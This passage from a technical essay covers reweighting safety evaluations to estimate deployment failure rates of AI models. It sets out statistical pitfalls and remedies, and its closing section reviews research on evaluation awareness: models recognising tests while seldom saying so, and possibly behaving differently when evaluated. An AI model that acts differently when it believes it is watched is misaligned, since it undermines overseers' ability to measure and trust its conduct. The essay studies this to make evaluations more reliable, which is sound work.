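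| λ | κ | Weight of agent tasks | Agent tasks' share of total weight | Self-normalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 899 | 500 | 50% | 2.73% |
| 0.0001 | 817 | 455 | 48% | 2.62% |
| 0.001 | 450 | 250 | 33% | 1.98% |
| 0.01 | 83 | 45 | 8.7% | 0.84% |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 1.3% | 0.40% |

At λ = 0.01, the condition number κ falls from 899 to 83, but the estimated failure rate is less than a third of the true rate. The penalty acts most strongly on the smallest eigenvalue, which here belongs to agent tasks, the category that supplies most of the failures. It therefore shrinks the weight of agent tasks by 91% and that of single questions by 1%.

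A single λ can't suit all three categories. Shrinking a coefficient reduces its noise but adds bias, and the penalty that minimises the squared error in direction k, again treating the evaluation sample as fixed, is

λ_k = μ_k v_k / g_k²

where g_k is the true average in deployment that ĝ estimates. With 1,000 deployment prompts, this gives about 0.002 for single questions and 0.000001 for agent tasks. Agent tasks are so common in deployment that noise in ĝ hardly affects their share, and they need almost no penalty on that account.

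The better reason for a penalty is noise in the evaluation. A set of 1,000 prompts would contain one agent task on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains exactly one, and the other categories fail at their expected rates, the unpenalised estimate is 0.23% when the model handles that task safely and 50.23% when it doesn't. With λ = 0.01, the two estimates are 0.40% and 9.1%. The penalty makes the estimate vary less but also makes it too low on average.

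When leave-one-out cross-validation removes the only agent task, the remaining evaluation has none, and the fitted weight for agent tasks rises to 0.5/λ. This makes the score much worse if λ is very small. With many deployment prompts, the score is lowest at a λ of about 0.002, where the estimate averages about 1.6%. That is closer to the truth than 0.84%, but still far too low.

### Remedies and their costs

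Using the reduced form of KuLSIF has no downside and removes most of the numerical difficulty. It leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't reduce sampling noise or the bias from the penalty.

Removing a feature can do equally little harm, for example when an analyst has prompt length in both words and characters and drops one of them. Merging categories is riskier, because it assumes that their prompts fail equally often. If the analyst combines long documents with agent tasks, κ falls to 8.9 with no penalty term. The merged category has a failure rate of 1.04% in the evaluation, nearly all of it from documents, and the estimate is 0.76%.

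Another option is to treat small eigenvalues differently. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* describes ridge penalties, early stopping and eigenvalue cut-offs as filters that replace 1/μ, the factor by which an unpenalised fit multiplies each direction:

| Filter | Replacement for 1/μ | Share of agent tasks' weight kept at λ = 0.01 | Self-normalised estimate |
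|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge penalty | 1/(μ + λ) | 9.1% | 0.84% |
| Early stopping | (1 − e^(−μ/λ))/μ | 9.5% | 0.85% |
| Cut-off | 1/μ if μ ≥ λ, otherwise 0 | 0% | 0.46% |

Early stopping halts an iterative solver before it converges. Like the cut-off, it improves on the ridge penalty by leaving the well-measured categories almost unchanged. But all three filters depend only on the evaluation eigenvalue, so they suppress agent tasks no matter how common those tasks are in deployment.

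The same paper's method for ratios without an upper limit does put deployment data into the matrix. It estimates the relative ratio, then caps the result and converts it back to an ordinary weight:

w(x) = (1 − ρ)w_ρ(x) / (1 − ρw_ρ(x))

With a mixing proportion of ρ = 0.1, the eigenvalue for agent tasks rises from 0.001 to 0.051, and κ with λ = 0.01 is only 14. The penalty shrinks the relative weight of agent tasks by 16%, from 9.82 to 8.21. Converting it back to an ordinary weight undoes this gain, because the denominator is close to zero when the relative weight is near its maximum of 10. The converted weight is 41 instead of 500, and the estimate is 0.80%. The paper proves that the method converges as the samples grow, under assumptions on the smoothness of the relative ratio and the tail of the ordinary one. In this example, the method would need a much smaller penalty.

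Reporting the estimate for several values of λ takes little extra work, since each fit is fast. In the agent example, a reader who saw the range from 0.40% to 2.73% would know that the estimate depends mostly on the penalty. However, the developer would no longer have a single number to publish. A narrow range is also only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. After the analyst merges documents with agent tasks, the estimate is stable, at 0.76% without a penalty and 0.74% with λ = 0.01, but the true rate is 2.73%.

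Grading more of the missing prompts raises the small eigenvalue itself. If the evaluators add 50 agent tasks to a set of 1,000 prompts that has only one, κ without a penalty falls to 18, and the estimate with λ = 0.01 averages 2.56%. The evaluators have to grade 50 more responses, and the new tasks have to resemble the ones users send.

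## When a few weights dominate the estimate

Prompts that are common in deployment but rare in the evaluation get large weights, so a single failure on one of them can change the estimated failure rate a lot. The variance of the estimate measures this instability, and it has a short formula if the weights are exact.

### The variance of a weighted failure rate

Let θ be the true deployment failure rate. The plain estimate averages n independent terms w(xᵢ)yᵢ, each with mean θ. Because the grade yᵢ is 0 or 1, yᵢ² equals yᵢ, and the variance of the estimate is

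(1/n) · (E_P[w(x)² f(x)] − θ²)

Here E_P[w²f] equals E_Q[wf], and θ² is negligible if failures are rare, so the variance is approximately

(θ/n) · W

where W is the average weight of the deployment prompts on which the model fails. The failure rate in a random sample of n deployment prompts would have a variance of about θ/n, so W is the factor by which weighting increases it.

In the worked example, an evaluation with 20% benign, 30% borderline and 50% adversarial prompts is reweighted to match traffic that is 97% benign. W is 2.41, and with n = 1,000 the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.218 percentage points, which is larger than the true failure rate of 0.197%. Failures on benign prompts make up half of that rate but account for 99% of the variance.

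### Effective sample size

Analysts often summarise a set of weights by its effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) starts from a more basic definition, which compares the variance of the weighted estimate with that of an average over a sample drawn directly from the target distribution. The usual formula follows from this definition if failure is unrelated to the weights. In large samples, the self-normalised estimate has variance

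(1/n) · E_P[w²(y − θ)²]

and if y and w are independent, this equals E_P[w²] · θ(1 − θ)/n. A direct sample of n/E_P[w²] deployment prompts would have the same variance. Replacing the expectations with sample averages gives (Σw)²/Σw².

In the worked example, the failure rate estimated from 1,000 prompts is as precise as one from 414 deployment prompts, although the effective sample size is only about 212. The effective sample size is 1,000 divided by E_P[w²], which is the average weight of all deployment prompts, 4.71. The precision depends instead on the average weight of the deployment prompts that fail, which is 2.41. This average is lower because half of the failures in deployment come from borderline and adversarial prompts, whose weights are tiny.

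The effective sample size can also overstate precision. In the earlier example where agent tasks make up half of deployment but 0.1% of the evaluation, 1,000 prompts have an effective sample size of 4, but the failure rate is only as precise as one from two deployment prompts. The calculated size can be much higher if the evaluation happens to contain no agent tasks, because the sample then lacks the prompts with the huge weights. It has about 900 single questions with a weight of 0.33 and 100 long documents with a weight of 2. Both Σw and Σw² are about 500, so the formula gives 500²/500 = 500.

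*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the assumptions and approximations behind the formula and concludes that the result is hard to consider even a reasonable approximation. The formula is still useful as a warning, because a low value shows that a few prompts carry most of the weight. A high value is much weaker evidence that the estimate is precise.

### What 1,000 prompts would show

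The estimates in the worked example have a standard deviation of 0.218 points, and they fall into separate clusters instead of scattering evenly around the truth. Each of the 200 benign prompts fails with probability 0.1%, and each benign failure adds 4.85/1,000, or 0.485 points, to the estimate. The table assumes that the other two categories fail at their expected rates.

| Benign failures in the evaluation | Probability | Estimated failure rate |
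|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 0.10% |
| One | 16% | 0.59% |
| Two or more | 2% | 1.07% or more |

The average over many such evaluations is 0.197%, but a single evaluation is unlikely to come close to it. Most estimates are about half the true rate, and most of the others are about three times as high.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation to derive a minimum sample size. If an evaluation prompt produces the rare event with probability r, the probability that none of n prompts produces it is (1 − r)ⁿ. The estimate can be reliable only if the expected number of events, nr, is large. In the worked example, the expected number of benign failures is only 0.2.

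The same weights cause much less relative error when estimating the accuracy of an ordinary classifier. If a classifier is wrong on 10% of prompts in every category, its weighted error rate would have a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, about a fifth of the true error rate. For the failure rate, the standard deviation is 111% of the true rate. Reducing it to a fifth of the true rate would take about 31,000 prompts with the same mix of categories.

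Engineers who simulate rare events, such as the collapse of a structure, choose a sampling distribution that makes those events more common. The ideal distribution contains only failures, in the proportions in which they would occur in real use. In the worked example, about half of the deployment failures are on benign prompts, but the evaluators made only a fifth of their prompts benign because they looked for failures where they are easiest to find. A random sample of the same number of deployment prompts would contain 4.85 times as many benign failures as the evaluation does.

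### The same conditioning with very different variance

Normal distributions show how quickly the variance can grow with the distance between P and Q. Suppose the features are normally distributed with unit variance and no correlation, P is centred on zero and Q on a vector δ. The density ratio is

w(x) = exp(δᵀx − ‖δ‖²/2)

and its second moment is

E_P[w²] = E_P[exp(2δᵀx)] · exp(−‖δ‖²) = exp(2‖δ‖²) · exp(−‖δ‖²) = exp(‖δ‖²)

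The effective sample size is therefore n · exp(−‖δ‖²). The simulation by Kanamori and colleagues had 10 features, each shifted by 0.2 in one setting and 0.5 in the other. The squared distances ‖δ‖² are 0.4 and 2.5, so the effective sample size falls from 67% of n to 8%. The condition number κ of the least-squares Hessian is the same in both settings. Better conditioning can make the fitted weights more accurate, but even with exact weights, 1,000 prompts in the second setting would be equivalent to only 82.

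When each of 100 simulated embedding coordinates shifts by 0.3, ‖δ‖² is 9 and E_P[w²] is about 8,100. An evaluation of 1,000 prompts then has a theoretical effective sample size of 0.12 prompts.

### How many prompts are enough

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, derive limits on the error from E_P[w²], which they relate to the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. They assume independent samples, exactly known weights and losses between 0 and 1. If no weight exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − ε,

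θ ≤ weighted estimate + 2M·log(1/ε)/(3n) + √(2E_P[w²]·log(1/ε)/n)

At 95% confidence, this adds 17.8 percentage points to the estimate in the worked example, which is far too much to be useful. A sharper version of their bound accounts for failures being rare and adds 1.7 points at the true failure rate, which is still almost nine times that rate.

They also prove a bound for weights with no upper limit, as long as E_P[w²] is finite. This bound shrinks as n^(−3/8), more slowly than the n^(−1/2) for bounded weights. For two normal distributions, E_P[w²] is finite only if the evaluation's standard deviation is more than about 71% of deployment's. A narrower evaluation has too few extreme prompts, and their weights are enormous. With a standard deviation of 1 in the evaluation and 10 in deployment, the largest weight among n prompts is roughly n^0.99, so one prompt can count for nearly as much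 as all the others together.

A large or infinite variance doesn't always mean that an estimate is bad, because extremely rare samples may produce most of it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, therefore study how many samples make a large error unlikely. Their answer depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, which is the average logarithm of the weight over deployment prompts:

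D = E_Q[log w(x)]

A sample much larger than exp(D) is enough for an accurate estimate, while one much smaller is not enough in the worst case. Both results assume overlap, independent samples and exact weights, although the self-normalised estimate only needs weights that are correct up to a constant factor. The threshold is sharp only if log w(x) varies little around D in deployment. If its typical variation is s, the logarithm of the required sample size is within a few multiples of s of D. The worst case for the plain estimate is a model that fails on every prompt. That model's estimated failure rate is the average weight, which is well below 1 when the sample is too small.

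One of their examples translates easily to prompts. Suppose there are 100 independent yes/no features, each present in 50% of evaluation prompts and 70% of deployment prompts. Then exp(D) is about 3,700, while E_P[w²] is about 2.8 million, which greatly overstates the number of prompts needed. The threshold of 3,700 is also imprecise, because one standard deviation of log w(x) corresponds to a factor of about 50.

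*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) attributes the difference to rare, very large weights, which dominate a second moment but have much less effect on an average of logarithms. The paper notes that exp(D) never exceeds E_P[w²] and that the gap between them has no upper limit. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derives minimum sample sizes from several measures of the difference between distributions, and finds that the Kullback–Leibler and χ² divergences give sharper ones than two symmetric measures. (The χ² divergence is E_P[w²] − 1.)

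#### Rare failures need a different threshold

In the worked example, exp(D) is only 4. A few prompts are enough for a small absolute error, because even an estimate of zero is within 0.2 percentage points of the truth. But a developer needs an error that is small relative to the failure rate. Chatterjee and Diaconis handle this case by replacing Q with the distribution of deployment failures. This raises the threshold to about 180, but the threshold is not sharp here, because failures on benign prompts have 485 times the weight of failures on adversarial ones.

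Beh and colleagues give an exact condition for this case. They consider a sequence of problems in which the failure rate, the distributions and the sample size may all change, and prove that the relative error vanishes if and only if

w(x)/(nθ) → 0

for a randomly chosen deployment failure x. The quantity on the left is the amount that one such failure adds to the estimate, divided by the true rate. For a benign failure in the worked example, it is 4.85/(1,000 × 0.00197) = 2.46. The evaluation would need many times 2,460 prompts before a single benign failure had only a small effect.

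The analyst can check this condition before any grading by dividing the largest weight by n and comparing the result with a plausible failure rate. In the worked example the result is 0.485%, so the evaluation can't measure a failure rate of about 0.2%.

### Warning signs in the weights

The most common check is the standard error calculated from the graded sample, which can be far too small. If the evaluation has no failures on benign prompts and the expected 6 on borderline prompts and 50 on adversarial prompts, the calculated standard error is 0.021 percentage points, a tenth of the true value. The usual 95% interval then runs from 0.06% to 0.14% and excludes the true rate of 0.197%. Intervals calculated this way miss the true rate in about four out of five evaluations.

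Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably fall within it, however different P and Q are. In their example with 100 features, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, even those where the estimate was far off.

They propose checking the largest weight's share of the total weight instead, averaged over repeated samples, and suggest a threshold of 1%. This check detects many cases in which a few prompts dominate, but they also construct a case where it fails because the sample almost never includes the prompt with the huge weight. It also misses the problem in the worked example, where the largest weight is 4.85 out of a total of 1,000. That is 0.5%, below the threshold, yet one benign failure would supply 83% of the estimated failure rate.

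Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, look at how quickly the largest weights thin out. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights in the sample. Its shape parameter, k, describes how heavy the tail is:

| Estimated k | Behaviour of the weighted estimate |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The weights have finite variance, though errors grow as k nears 0.5 |
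| 0.5 to 0.7 | The variance is infinite, but smoothed weights still work in practice |
| 0.7 to 1 | Convergence is too slow to be practical, and error estimates are unreliable |
| Above 1 | The weights have no finite mean, and the bias can be large |

For normal distributions with the same centre, k is 1 − s², where s is the evaluation's standard deviation divided by deployment's. So k exceeds 0.5 when s is below 0.71, which is the limit on s in Cortes and colleagues' result, and exceeds 0.7 when s is below 0.55. A k above 1 would imply an infinite mean, but true density ratios have a mean of 1, so an estimate of k above 1 suggests that the sample is too small or the fitted weights are wrong.

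Vehtari and colleagues also recommend a version of the diagnostic that includes the outcome, because large weights matter only if they affect the average being estimated. When the outcome y can be zero, they multiply each weight by √(1 + y²). With safe and unsafe grades, this factor is 1 for a safe response and 1.41 for an unsafe one, so the result hardly depends on which prompts failed. In the worked example, the method would use the 95 largest weights, which are all 4.85, so there is no tail to fit even though the failure estimate is unstable.

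None of these checks can reveal failures that the evaluation didn't produce, but a separate confidence limit for each important category can show how high its failure rate could still be. With no failures among 200 benign prompts, the 95% upper limit on the benign failure rate is 1.5%. The limit on the overall failure rate is then also about 1.5%, without allowing for noise in the other categories. This is more than seven times the true rate, but 200 prompts can't support a lower limit at that confidence level.

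### Reducing the variance

Most remedies make the estimate more stable but add some bias. The table shows how several of them perform on the worked example with 1,000 prompts. The last column, the root-mean-square error, combines bias and standard deviation.

| Treatment | Average estimate | Standard deviation (points) | Root-mean-square error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights, plain or self-normalised | 0.197% | 0.218 | 0.218 |
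| Weights clipped at 2, plain | 0.140% | 0.092 | 0.108 |
| Weights clipped at 2, self-normalised | 0.326% | 0.214 | 0.250 |
| Benign prompts left out, plain | 0.100% | 0.021 | 0.099 |
| Benign and borderline prompts merged | 1.28% | 0.49 | 1.19 |

#### Self-normalisation

Self-normalisation has a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and it hardly changes the variance when failures are rare. With too few prompts, it can also hide a problem. In the earlier example, an evaluation with no agent tasks has an average weight of about 0.5. The true weights average 1, so the shortfall is a clear sign that something is missing. Normalisation removes this sign by bringing the average back to 1, but the estimate is 0.46% when the true rate is 2.73%. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe an extreme case in which a model fails on every low-weight prompt and on no high-weight prompt. If the evaluation has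 far fewer prompts than their threshold, it probably contains only low-weight prompts, and the self-normalised failure rate is then 100%.

#### Clipping and smoothing

Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen limit with that limit. This can only lower the plain estimate, because the clipped prompts count for less and failures are never negative, but it can move the self-normalised estimate in either direction. In the worked example, the self-normalised estimate rises because clipping shrinks the weights of benign prompts, which fail least often.

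A rule by Ionides, which Vehtari and colleagues build on, sets the limit at √n times the average weight. The limit rises with the sample size, so the bias eventually disappears. With 1,000 prompts, the limit is about 32, so the rule leaves the weights in the worked example unchanged. But it cuts the weight of an agent task from 500 to 32, which lowers the self-normalised estimate from 2.73% to 0.73%.

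Cortes and colleagues tested clipping in a simulated classification task. It had no effect until they clipped the largest 1% of the weights, and then the classifier got worse. They expect clipping to help less when large weights reflect real differences between the distributions than when they come from errors in the fit. Their alternative sorts the prompts by weight into groups and gives each prompt its group's average weight. In their simulation, the classifier learned faster with these averages than with the original weights. When estimating a failure rate, averaging introduces bias if failures are more common at one end of a group than at the other.

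Some methods that fit the ratio by least squares also clip it. Kengne and Mossa Ockegna (2026), in *Adaptive deep nonparametric regression from dependent data under covariate shift*, fit the ratio with a neural network and truncate the result when the true ratio has no upper limit. They prove that a regression using these weights can still learn at close to the best possible rate if every moment of the ratio is finite.

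In Pareto smoothing, Vehtari and colleagues replace the largest weights with the values expected from the fitted Pareto distribution, keeping their order and capping them at the largest original weight. The largest weights still differ from one another, so the estimate has less downward bias than with clipping. The method works only if the weights in the sample indicate the shape of the tail, so it can't account for a separate group of prompts that the evaluation missed.

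The table also shows why an analyst shouldn't choose among these treatments by root-mean-square error alone. Leaving out the benign prompts gives the smallest error, but on average it misses half of the failures that users would see. A safety estimate that is consistently too low may do more harm than one with a larger error that can go in either direction.

#### Calibration to known margins

Raking matches only known totals, called margins, so it avoids estimating a detailed ratio. Brenning and Suesse describe it as a stable approximation to density ratio weighting. For their maps, they divided each continuous property into five classes so that no weight depended on a few extreme values.

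The bias comes from differences between prompts in the same class. In the worked example, an analyst who knows only how many deployment prompts are adversarial has to merge benign and borderline prompts into one class, with a weight of 1.99. This raises the effective sample size from 212 to about 505, but the estimated failure rate averages 1.28%, more than six times the true rate. The estimate is too high because borderline prompts fail 20 times as often as benign ones and make up 60% of the merged class in the evaluation but less than 3% in deployment.

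#### Doubly robust estimates

The doubly robust estimate can use any model f̂(x) that predicts the chance of failure, not only a linear one:

(1/m) Σ f̂(x′ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ ŵ(xᵢ)(yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))

The bias of the doubly robust estimate depends on the product of the errors in its two models, so it can be small even if both models are only fairly good. Morrison and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations. Without weights, the estimated prediction error was 12% too low. The doubly robust estimate was unbiased when either model was correct but biased when both were wrong. With flexible models for both, the bias was 1.1%. In their lung cancer data, the standard error was 0.0075 for weighting alone, 0.0067 for the doubly robust estimate and 0.0049 for the prediction model alone.

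The improvement is much smaller when failures are rare and unpredictable. Even if the analyst in the worked example knew the exact failure probability in each category, the standard deviation would still be 0.218 points. This is because when a benign prompt with a predicted failure rate of 0.1% fails, the error is 0.999, and it is multiplied by a weight of 4.85. A predictor reduces the variance substantially only if it can identify which prompts will fail.

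Using the predictions without the weighted correction would avoid this noise, but the estimate would then depend entirely on the predictor, which has few or no benign failures to learn from. Failure data from earlier models could help if the new model fails on similar prompts.

Grading more responses reduces the variance without adding bias. If the evaluators add 2,000 benign prompts to the original 1,000 and recalculate the weights, the standard deviation falls to 0.069 points. If the model has the same small chance of failing on every benign prompt, an easier option is to generate ten responses to each of the original 200 benign prompts, which lowers the probability of seeing no benign failure from 82% to 14%. But if the model always fails on one benign prompt in 1,000 and never on the others, repeated responses add no information.

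### Confidence intervals with fitted weights

The formulas for variance and effective sample size treat the weights as known. Fitted weights also depend on which prompts happened to be in the two samples, so a valid interval must account for that uncertainty. In the worked example, a deployment sample of 1,000 prompts would contain about five adversarial ones, but could easily contain three or eight. Uncertainty about the category shares contributes a standard deviation of 0.024 points to the estimated failure rate. This is much smaller than the true sampling error of 0.218 points, but larger than the sampling error of 0.021 points that an analyst would calculate after seeing no failures on benign prompts.

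Treating fitted weights as fixed can also make an interval too wide. For a model that fails on every prompt, the plain estimate with exact weights has a standard deviation of 6.1 points if the evaluators draw prompts at random. If the analyst instead calculates the weights from the category counts in the same sample, the weights average exactly 1, so the estimate is always 100%.

#### Sample splitting

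A flexible method can fit accidental patterns in the prompts that it later weights. Sample splitting, or cross-fitting, prevents this. The analyst divides the data into several parts, fits the weights and the failure predictor on all parts but one, applies them to the part left out, and repeats this for each part. *Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference* (Li, Jiang and Zhang, 2026) estimates density ratios this way when combining a small set of reliable labels with large datasets labelled by machine learning models.

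Splitting alone doesn't add the uncertainty in the weights to the interval. With weighting only, the standard error still depends on the variation among the graded prompts and leaves out the noise in the deployment sample. The doubly robust estimate includes both sources:

standard error² = s_P²/n + s_Q²/m

Here s_P² is the variance of ŵ(xᵢ)(yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ)) among evaluation prompts, and s_Q² is the variance of f̂(x′ⱼ) among deployment prompts. In large samples, errors in the fitted weights have little further effect, because they matter only when multiplied by errors in the predictor.

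Morrison and colleagues point out that this advantage matters for flexible models. A standard interval around a weighting-only estimate requires the error in the weights to shrink as fast as 1/√n, and with machine learning methods it usually shrinks more slowly. The doubly robust estimate allows the errors of both models to shrink more slowly than this if their combined rate is fast enough.

#### Resampling both sets of prompts

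To estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, the analyst draws n graded prompts and m deployment prompts with replacement, refits the weights, recalculates the failure rate, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results includes the noise from both samples. If the original analysis chose the kernel width and penalty by cross-validation, each repetition should repeat the cross-validation. uLSIF suits this well because each fit is fast.

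The resampling should match how the data were collected. Morrison and colleagues took their sample of people eligible for screening from a survey that selected people in clusters, so they preserved the clusters when resampling. Deployment prompts from one user often resemble each other, so an analyst should resample users, together with all their prompts. Resampling individual prompts would make the deployment sample look more informative than it is.

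A bootstrap can't create kinds of failure that are absent from the original data. If none of the 200 benign prompts failed, none will fail in any resample, and the interval will again be too narrow. The category limit of 1.5% is more informative here. Resampling also doesn't correct the bias from a large ridge penalty, since every repetition has a similar bias.

Even a correct allowance for fitted weights may leave the interval too narrow. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, cite studies across many sites in which intervals based only on covariate shift missed the true value too often. They model part of the difference between two populations as many small random changes, which affect outcomes as well as inputs. When all of the difference is of this kind, the gap between the two samples' averages of any quantity has variance

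(1/n + 1/m + τ²) · Var

where Var is the quantity's variance in the source population and τ² measures the strength of the random changes. More prompts shrink the first two terms but not τ². Jin and Rothenhäusler estimate τ² from the inputs alone, so an analyst could do this without graded deployment responses. They also warn that a detailed density ratio can fit these random changes as though they were systematic, which makes the weights more variable. On three real datasets, their combination of weighting, outcome prediction and pooling reduced the mean squared error relative to weighting methods. It also brought the intervals closer to their stated coverage where those from covariate shift alone were too narrow.

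## Shifts that prompt weights cannot correct

Grading more prompts makes a reweighted failure rate more precise, but four kinds of error can remain even with exact weights and unlimited prompts. They differ in what an analyst can learn about them before release.

| Problem | What goes wrong | What can reveal it before release |
|---|---|---|
| Missing overlap | Some deployment prompts have no counterpart in the evaluation | A sample of deployment prompts, without grades |
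| Unrecorded context | Failure depends on something besides the prompt's features | Usage logs for tools and earlier messages, but little for users' circumstances |
| Changed behaviour | The model responds differently to the same prompt because it recognises a test | Experiments on the model, but no comparison of prompts |
| Later drift | Users change what they send after the analyst takes the sample | Only indirect evidence from earlier releases |

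### Prompts with no counterpart

Let c be the share of deployment prompts for which p(x) is zero. The deployment failure rate has two parts:

θ = (1 − c) · θ_covered + c · θ_uncovered

The evaluation provides evidence only about θ_covered, so θ_uncovered could be anything from 0 to 100%. In a large sample with exact weights, the plain estimate approaches (1 − c) · θ_covered, which is too low by at most c because it leaves out every uncovered prompt. The self-normalised estimate approaches θ_covered, which amounts to assuming that uncovered prompts fail as often as covered ones.

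When failures are rare, even a small share of uncovered traffic can substantially change the deployment failure rate. In the worked example, the evaluation covers all three categories and the failure rate is 0.197%. If 1% of deployment traffic had no counterpart in the evaluation and the covered prompts still failed at 0.197%, the deployment rate could be anywhere from 0.195% to 1.195%. To limit the error to about a tenth of the failure rate, the uncovered share would have to be 0.02% or less. Assuming that uncovered prompts fail no more often than adversarial ones, at 10%, would lower the upper limit to 0.295%, but the evaluation contains no evidence for that assumption.

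The analyst can estimate c without grading any responses. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, note that overlap is testable in principle but difficult to test with many features. If a random sample of m deployment prompts contains no uncovered ones, the 95% upper limit on c is about 3/m. Showing that c is at most 0.02% therefore takes about 15,000 deployment prompts.

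Broad labels can make c look smaller than it is. For example, some users might hide a forbidden request inside an uploaded file, while all the adversarial prompts in the evaluation are typed messages. If both kinds have the same label, the analyst will not notice that the evaluation has no requests hidden in files.

### Context outside the prompt

A model's response can depend on the developer's system prompt (its standing instructions), earlier messages, stored memories of the user and the available tools. Whether the response is safe can also depend on who receives it. Let u stand for all of this context, and let f(x, u) be the chance of failure on prompt x in context u. The average failure rates for the same prompt are then

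evaluation: Σ p(u|x) f(x, u)

deployment: Σ q(u|x) f(x, u)

The two averages can differ even if f(x, u) is the same in both settings, because some contexts may be more common in deployment. Context is then a hidden property, as Chen and colleagues use the term.

In *Safe for Whom?* (2026), Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues studied how users' circumstances affect safety grades. They wrote health and finance questions based on Reddit posts and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in each field then invented profiles of users with low, medium or high vulnerability. A language model graded each answer on a seven-point safety scale, once without a profile and once with each of several profiles.

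In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to get in shape for a big event, and the model suggests a moderate calorie deficit and regular exercise. This advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

Without a profile, the average scores ranged from 4.6 to 5.1 across the three models and two subjects, close to the scale's "safe" level of 5. For highly vulnerable users, they ranged from 2.8 to 3.2, close to "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability, the scores were slightly higher than without a profile, so a single average would hide both overestimates and underestimates of safety.

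The answers in this comparison were identical, so the drop from 5 to 3 shows that the grade depends on context. A change in grades is enough to make a reweighted failure rate wrong, even if the models behave the same way. Suppose that in the worked example, 5% of benign prompts come from vulnerable users, for whom 2% of the answers are unsafe. The benign failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.195%, and the overall rate from 0.197% to 0.289%. Weights based on the prompts would not account for this increase, because the grading in the evaluation did not consider those users.

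Users sometimes mention their circumstances, which could bring the context into the prompt. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collecting new answers. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but remained about a point below the scores from a grader without the profile. It made little difference whether the researchers chose the facts professionals considered most relevant or those users said they would be most likely to share, and the two lists were nearly the same.

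The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers did not check the grader against human experts, and describing a user as vulnerable may itself make a language model grade more harshly. They chose the profiles as clear illustrations, so the results don't show how many real users resemble the vulnerable ones. The study did not cover memory or multi-turn conversations.

Developers can record some kinds of context more easily. Their logs usually contain the system prompt, earlier messages and available tools, which an analyst can turn into features. These features help only if they also vary in the evaluation. If every evaluation prompt opens a new conversation without tools, none of them overlap with requests made 20 messages into a coding task. Evaluators can measure how much context changes the failure rate by running the same prompts in several contexts, though they will have more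 responses to grade.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It violates the covariate shift assumption if the model then responds differently than it would to a user. The analyst needs to know how often models recognise tests and whether recognition changes their behaviour.

#### How often models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models recognize evaluations by showing them 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from deployment. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it seemed to come from a test, and the share of "evaluation" answers was the transcript's score. The paper reports the AUROC, which is the chance that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random deployment transcript. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and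 1 is perfect.

The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best. However, the measured ability depends partly on the choice of transcripts. Every model judged conversations with Claude to be more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models. In a separate experiment with six models, which model wrote the deployment transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores.

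These figures measure what a model can do when someone asks it directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on recognition during an ordinary test, assuming the models answer honestly.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has had mixed success in making its tests realistic. Its coding environment in the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* produced transcripts that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. But when UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, all the models in the study could reliably tell its scenarios from deployment data when prompted. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but the institute said it couldn't rule out that they were behaving differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

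Counting how often a model mentions being tested can greatly understate how often it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. Newer models don't always disclose less, however. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, voices evaluation awareness significantly more often than earlier models.

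#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar et al., 2026) tested whether a statement about the setting affects how often models comply with harmful requests. The study gave 35 open models 200 prompts from HarmBench, adding different framings to the same requests. The table shows average compliance according to two graders, a language model and a simple keyword rule.

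| Framing | Compliance, language model grader | Compliance, keyword grader |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 18.0% | 17.9% |
| The situation is real | 12.2% | 17.3% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% | 17.4% |

Both statements made the models more cautious, according to the language model grader. The statement that the situation was real reduced compliance slightly more than the mention of a grader did. It should have increased compliance if the models behaved well only when they believed someone was testing them. The models may become more careful when a prompt emphasises that the response matters. The keyword grader missed most of the effect, so an evaluation with a crude grader could wrongly suggest that the framing makes no difference.

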